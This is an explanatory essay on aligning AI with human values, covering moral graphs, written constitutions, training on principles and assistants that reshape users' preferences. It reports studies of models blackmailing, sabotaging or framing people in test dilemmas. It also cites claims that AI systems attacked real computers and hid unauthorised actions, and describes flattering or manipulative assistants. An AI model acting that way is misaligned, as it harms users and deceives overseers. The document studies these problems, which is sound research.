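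The cards are more specific than a word such as "honesty", so people who all value honesty can have cards that show different values. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Klingefjord (2024) describes three such people. One pays attention to whether they can fully stand behind what they say, another to whether the listener might take their words too strongly, and the third to the quality of their evidence.

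The researchers rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm Google developed for web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that other arrows point to. Suppose participants judge that igniting a child's curiosity is wiser than inspiring discipline, and that finding out what the child is worried about is wiser still. One arrow then points to curiosity, one to finding out about the worry and none to discipline, so counting arrows would leave the first two tied. PageRank, with its usual settings, gives discipline 18% of the total score, curiosity 34% and finding out about the worry 47%. The ranking assumes that wisdom is transitive, much as the Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are. The real graph contained one small circle, and the researchers ignored its arrows.

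The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of them ended up with a value card. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value's final position was fair. Participants whose first message sounded ideological felt as well represented as the rest.

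People largely agreed about which values were wiser. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the project, the researchers had enough votes to consider 71 arrows and dropped only two of them over disagreement about the direction. But each participant judged only three stories, for a total of about 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per arrow on average. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to present each change as a gain in wisdom. A story about the opposite change might have been just as convincing, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a good story can sway people.

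They also tested whether values carry over to new situations by asking participants which cards should guide the answer to their chosen question. Participants approved cards from other questions as often as cards from their own, at about 38% each. But the software had picked cards that resembled the participant's own value. Cards that suit every question equally well may also be too general to help answer any of them.

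Some evidence suggests that the method can bring forward the values of people with relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value on one question.

Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, so participants judged a process and a diagram. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects their satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some of them dislike. The researchers suggest training a model by finding the highest-ranked value for each situation and having human raters or an AI score how well an answer follows it.

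### Adding structure to values

A larger team including Klingefjord, Lowe, Edelman and Zhi-Xuan has since turned these ideas into a research programme. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick" models of value, which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. Its objection to preferences is that a choice looks the same whether it comes from a lasting value, social pressure or an addiction.

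They also object to writing values in plain text. Suppose a chatbot has been instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could help the student pass by answering, help the student learn by refusing, or explain the concepts and leave the answers out. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which of these it should do, and the developer can't be sure the model will interpret the word the same way next time.

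Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to restrict what counts as a value or norm without deciding in advance which ones are right. A developer can:

- accept only criteria that people regard as part of living well, and leave out mere means such as getting rich
- require a link to real life, for instance that a community actually follows the norm
- check that the value remains useful across different people and situations
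- require a new value to improve on an old one, by correcting an omission or reconciling two values that conflict

The moral graph uses the first and last of these. An assistant that worked this way might ask a user who wants to be healthier whether they care about enjoying physical activity or about living longer, instead of optimising whatever is easiest to measure.

The team acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It is also unclear how much their structure would help with interpretation. A value card is a few lines of text, and a person or a language model still has to decide whether an answer follows it. The card narrows the question, but two judges could interpret it differently, as they could the word "helpful".

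### Constitutions and model specifications

Developers have mostly chosen written principles. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which guides training with a short list of principles called a constitution. The model criticises and revises its own answers, then trains on the revisions. For the rest of the fine-tuning, an AI judge compares pairs of answers using the principles, so the method depends on how reliably the judge applies them.

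Anthropic's employees wrote the first constitution. In 2023, the company tried a version with public input. Participants submitted statements on pol.is, a deliberation website, and voted on one another's. The process favoured statements with support from groups that otherwise disagreed. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that these included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Almost anyone can agree with the second statement, because everyone can supply their own idea of what the right thing is.

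Constitutions have since become much longer. Anthropic's current one, *Claude's Constitution*, is about 20,000 words long, and the company uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models and is the final authority for the rest of their training. Anthropic explains its reasons throughout the document because it thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) contrasts the document with an earlier version that focused on explicit principles rather than judgment in particular situations.

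OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues list it with constitutional AI as an example of values in plain text, and their objection about "helpful" applies to both companies' documents. A longer document can reduce the problem by covering more cases and explaining each rule's purpose, but it also has more passages that can conflict.

### Does training on principles change behaviour?

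In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well different kinds of training prevent misconduct. They used fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after further training on different data. A token is a word or part of a word.

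| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of answers with such reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas and used about a twenty-eighth as much text. It was also much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This difference matters because training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate automated audits. On an older version of Anthropic's broader audit, the model trained on advice behaved best overall.

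To produce the advice, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only showing good behaviour, and that doing both seems to work best. But the rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasons lowered the misbehaviour rate.

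The trained model misbehaved more when the researchers selected its training examples with the preference model from their RLHF training than when they used an AI judge. They think the preference model was poor at judging proper behaviour in such dilemmas. It might have done better if raters had compared answers to more of these dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two studies used different documents and models, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the details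 of the training matter a lot.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. A developer can therefore write good principles and still get a model that breaks them. None of these experiments tests whether the principles are the ones people want.

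### Values can be constructed too

Norms, values and principles all come from people's answers, and people may construct those answers just as they construct preferences. Someone's idea of a good assistant may depend on whether they happen to picture a secretary or a friend. Voters on a public website respond to the wording of each statement, and a company's employees may settle on a principle because of the example they discussed that morning.

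In the moral graph interviews, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute. They may have recognised a value they already held, or assembled one in 15 minutes with GPT-4's help. Their approval of the values card doesn't show which, since people in the choice blindness experiments also defended choices they had not made.

Asking about past decisions partly protects the interview from the interviewer's influence, because a participant who describes helping a friend through a similar choice is drawing on something that happened before the interview. But the interviewer still influences which memories come up and chooses the wording of the card, so Edelman and colleagues' interviews are open to a problem they themselves warn about. When written principles come out of long conversations with an AI system, they say, it becomes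 hard to tell what users wanted from what they merely accepted at the system's suggestion.

When people give reasons for their preferences, it can be less harmful that they constructed those preferences on the spot, at least for public rules. Suppose a participant suggests that a chatbot should be careful with advice on extreme diets because some of its users are teenagers with eating disorders. Other people can check how large the risk is and weigh it against the inconvenience to everyone else, which they couldn't do if the participant had only chosen between two answers. It hardly matters whether the participant held this view before being asked, because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, a reason can justify an action even if it did not cause it.

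This defence doesn't work for personal taste. If a user invents a reason for liking bullet points, the reason may sound sensible but is poor evidence that they will like bullet points tomorrow.

Broad agreement on a principle helps if people's errors are independent, but people can endorse the same wording and still disagree about what it requires. Suppose 90% of people endorse the principle that an assistant should respect users' autonomy. If these supporters split evenly on whether the assistant should mention a risk that the user hasn't asked about, two of them picked at random will disagree about that case half the time. A developer can detect such disagreement by asking supporters to apply the principle to actual answers.

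Publishing the principles also makes mistakes easier to find, though only the developer can correct them. Anyone can quote a sentence from a constitution, argue that it is wrong and propose a better one, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers in a reward model.

### Who decides when people disagree?

At present, companies decide what the written principles say. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote Claude's current constitution, and they list several Claude models as contributors and thank external reviewers for feedback. The public did not vote on the text. A public document makes the company's responsibility clearer than a majority of anonymous raters does, but it doesn't give the company the authority that Coyne reserves for a representative group whose decision the developer has agreed to follow.

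Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several options when people can't agree. Developers could avoid endless negotiations by using norms that people would hypothetically accept. If a system hardly affects anyone else, each group could have its own. Where a system could seriously harm others, they hope the parties will still agree on minimum safety standards.

Each answer requires someone to make a judgement. Someone has to predict what people would accept, and the prediction may depend on how the person making it describes the case. Someone also has to judge which effects on others are serious. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a model reproducing their stories, even if most users would enjoy reading them. But readers and authors may well disagree about who deserves a veto.

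The moral graph has the same gap. Klingefjord and colleagues leave out an arrow when participants disagree about its direction, which lets the model use its own discretion. For conflicts over power, where no value satisfies both sides, they suggest separate personalised models or another method such as voting. They left out only about 4% of arrows, but they collected values from one country on three questions. Disagreements may be much more common between countries with very different cultures.

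### Judgments people can't put into words

Defenders of preference-based training can reply that people often recognise a good answer without being able to explain what makes it good. A grieving reader may feel that a message of condolence is insincere, even though it is polite and warm and mentions the person who died. The model could not have learned what was wrong with the message from a principle such as "be sincere". By comparing many such messages, readers can teach a model to tell sincere ones from insincere ones, even though none of them could write down the difference.

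The interviews give this reply some support. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people who are asked about their values usually give goals, rules or slogans, and need careful questions to get past these. Even then, a value card can list only what the participant managed to say.

But a comparison can't show whether the reader noticed the insincerity or just preferred the shorter message. Unless developers repeat the comparison and vary the messages' length, they could mistake a preference for short messages for a judgment the reader couldn't put into words.

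Principles and comparisons can also work together. Raters could compare answers by how well they follow a value card, as Klingefjord and colleagues suggest. The card would define what to judge, and the raters' choices would give the model examples of following it. Raters can still misread the card or change their minds, so the developer would need to check their consistency. A published rule could settle whether the chatbot answers the question about objects used in self-harm at all, because people need to be able to challenge that decision. Comparisons would be more useful for teaching it how to refuse without sounding cold.

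## What if the AI system helps to form the preferences it is trained on?

An assistant that learns from its users can also change what they want through the experiences it gives them. Suppose Nadia chooses a warm reply over a plain one 60% of the time, so her assistant gives her warm replies for a month. When it next offers her both styles, she chooses the warm one 80% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two styles' scores has grown from 0.41 to 1.39. The assistant seems to have judged her taste correctly, so it makes its replies even warmer.

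A month of plain replies might have made her prefer those instead. She may have discovered that she likes warmth, as Plott and Simonson would suggest, or she may just have got used to it. Her choices would look the same either way, and they could be stable enough to pass every consistency check. To tell the difference, the developer would need to compare her with similar users whose assistant had not adapted.

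### Do conversations change what people want?

Most experiments on this question concern political opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began to argue against those participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Over the next eight weeks, this hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their views. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the two effects were equivalent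 to changes in support of 1 and 21 percentage points.

Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because only 60% of the people in that group ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. If the instruction had no effect on the other 40%, its effect on the 60% was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. The open conversation may also look more powerful than it was, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a separate test about social media, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later.

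This is reassuring about secret political campaigns, but less so about personalisation. A personalised assistant can adapt its tone in every reply, not just when one subject comes up, and it will often agree with the user instead of arguing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated the models' answers more highly. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instruction to persuade them.

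In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI system or a stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human.

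In a 28-day study with OpenAI, the same researchers had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those whose daily prompts were personal, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 32% to 43%. It rose from 25% to 34% among people who could talk about anything, and stayed at about 20% among those with non-personal prompts.

Some of this change may be ordinary learning. In the five-minute experiments, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected, which is a good reason to choose it again. Shi and colleagues recorded only what people said they would do, not whom they actually turned to.

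*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal problems with a flattering system became more inclined to ask it for advice, relative to friends and family, than those who had a neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

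In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging system without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Training on those choices would make the assistant more flattering, and its users might then bring it more of their problems.

People can also come to want something more while liking it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a model tried to befriend 2,028 British adults, who talked to it every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Yet the friendlier versions increased people's desire for future AI companionship by about 6 points,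 with no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. A single conversation had no clear effect on this desire a month later. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings developers typically train on overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

None of these experiments tested the whole feedback loop, because the researchers set the system's style in advance and did not retrain it on participants' changing answers. There is good evidence that an assistant can change what people say they want, usually by a modest amount. It is not yet known whether repeated training would make the change grow.

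### When the reward function changes

Standard training looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward under one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, instead let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both the outside world and this state of mind, with probabilities

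$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the system's action. The reward $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ for the same action now differs between states of mind, so someone has to decide which state of mind counts.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who values being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for one step, he returns to his original state. The table gives the total value of each possible pair of actions.

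| System's two actions | By Bob's initial preferences | By his final preferences | By his preferences at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone, leave alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Show, show | −200 | 200 | 0 |
| Show, leave alone | −90 | −90 | −200 |
| Leave alone, show | −90 | 0 | −90 |

The system should leave Bob alone if it is judged by his initial preferences. If it is judged by his final preferences, it should show him conspiracy theories at both steps, because that turns him into someone who approves. If each step is judged by his preferences at the time, leaving him alone scores higher over two steps. Over three steps, showing him a theory every time scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30.

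Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF most resembles judging by final preferences. Raters compare answers after reading them, so flattery or a confident tone in the answers may already have influenced the raters.

Judging the system by a person's initial preferences also has problems. If Bob had started as a believer, the system would have kept him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Retraining it on his new answers might not help, since if he still believed, he would ask for more of the same. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

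The researchers compare eight objectives, and each has a cost:

| What the system maximises | Cost |
|---|---|
| Approval at each moment | It can pay to change people early so that they are easier to please later |
| Approval by the person's final preferences | The system gains from any influence that wins approval in the end |
| Approval by their initial preferences | It can lock people into old preferences or make them miserable |
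| Approval by the preferences they would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still influence them badly |
| Approval at each moment, without altering how preferences would have developed | The system may be able to do very little |
| Approval at the current step only | It can't plan ahead, and clickbait may still pay |
| Approval by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the set |
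| Results that every possible state of mind finds at least as good as inaction, with no further gain possible for one at no cost to another | Often only inaction qualifies |

In Bob's case, the last objective permits only leaving him alone. These examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows every state of mind and how each action changes it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective would remain difficult even with complete knowledge of what people say they want.

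### Managing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems inevitably influence what people want. They propose Constructive Alignment, which treats alignment as a control problem in which the designer limits how a system may steer people's preferences over time. The designer must also consider how the system frames options and asks questions, since this can influence people as much as its answers do.

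One account divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. At midnight, Nadia may want to keep chatting, although she aims to sleep earlier, thinks of herself as a reliable colleague and values her health.

Under their proposal, the system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

- **Coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between the layers.
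- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve of what happened when they look back at the end of a set period.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not change preferences too much or too quickly.
- **Sound information:** it should not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind a preference less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain it is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

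If reflective endorsement were the only requirement, the system could convert Bob, because once he believed, he would approve of his conversion. The limit on false information would prevent this if the theories were false. A limit on influence could also prevent it, but might also stop a tutor from helping a student come to love mathematics. Kanwal and Tran therefore compare the system's influence with a baseline, which for education might be a human tutor.

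Of the five, influence is the easiest to measure today. If $\pi$ is the system and $\pi_0$ is the baseline, the total influence must stay within a budget $B$:

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between users' average preferences under each system. A developer can estimate this distance by randomly giving some users the baseline system, much as Velez and colleagues did. But shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the averages, and the developer can't tell from the experiment how much the system changed any particular user's preferences.

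Developers can measure how accurate users' beliefs are when the facts are known. For example, if a user's confidence in a false claim rises from 60% to 90%, the squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.81. Developers can partly measure endorsement by asking people later whether they regret what happened, although the system may have influenced that answer too.

Coherence is harder to measure because the developer first has to find out what someone prefers at each layer, and those answers may be constructed. Researchers often define empowerment by how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next. They can calculate this in a simple simulation, but nobody has a comparable measure for a user's life. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of measures, baselines and acceptable limits to future research.

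### Is there a true preference to protect?

Welfare economists face a similar problem when a person's choices contradict each other. Suppose that at breakfast Nadia asks her assistant to end their chats at eleven, but at midnight she always chooses to continue.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that one option should count as clearly better for a person only if they never choose the other when both are available, no matter how or when they face the choice. If Nadia always chooses replies that admit mistakes, morning and night, the assistant can safely provide them. Her choices about when to go to bed conflict, so neither option counts as better.

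Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard some choices, such as those made by someone who misunderstood the options. Edelman and colleagues object that deciding which conditions to exclude requires a judgment about what is good for people, and that this judgment can't be derived from their choices.

After a month of warm replies from an assistant that adapts to her, Nadia might choose warmth under every wording. The developer would therefore have to apply the rule to her choices from before that month as well. If those conflicted with her later choices, the rule would not rank the two styles.

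Other economists try to work out what people would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this preference purification in 2016, and criticised it for assuming that psychological errors distort the preferences of a rational agent inside each person. An assistant that followed this approach might decide that Nadia really wants to sleep and end the chat.

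Purification works well for factual mistakes, such as a customer's false belief about a television's resolution. It is much less clear which of Nadia's choices is the mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't settle that. If she constructs a preference each time she decides, there may be no error-free preference to find.

Sugden draws a different conclusion in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He argues that if people have no true preferences beneath their inconsistent choices, economists should protect their opportunity to get what they want when they want it, even if they want something else later. On this view, the assistant would offer Nadia both a reminder and the chance to continue, and make its style easy for her to change, without trying to work out which choice reflects her real self.

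This protects users from an assistant that overrules them, but not from one that changes what they want. Bob could have a button that turns off conspiracy theories but never want to press it once he believes them. Protecting opportunity therefore needs to be combined with some limit on influence.

### The charge of paternalism

Any attempt to protect people from their own choices can be criticised as paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after it does, she feels energetic and is glad it did. Her rewards are the same as Bob's, so no rule that uses only rewards can side with Bob's initial preferences and Diana's later ones, as many people would. Diana may also have had a good reason to rest.

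It matters whether the user asked for the interference. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If it refuses, it enforces her earlier decision but overrules what she wants now, and she has to live with the refusal. Reminding her of the instruction and then letting her decide would interfere less.

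The charge is weaker when a developer restricts how the assistant tries to influence people. An assistant that stops flattering its users doesn't prevent them from believing or doing anything, although it withholds something that many of them want, as the choices in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggest. But the developer has to give the assistant some tone, and training it to win immediate approval is also a decision about how to influence users. Shi and colleagues suggest that when a conversation becomes emotional, an assistant could encourage people to seek support from others as well. This influence is mild, and users can ignore it.

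The charge is strongest when the assistant acts against a clear, informed request because of a preference the developer has inferred. The developer may be wrong about the user, and may also profit from one interpretation. A company that earns more from longer chats, for example, has a reason to believe that Nadia really wants to continue. The company could ask her in the morning whether she would like a reminder, show the reminder at eleven and let her carry on if she chooses. Ending the chat against her wishes would require much better evidence than her breakfast request, unless she had asked the assistant in advance to hold her to it.
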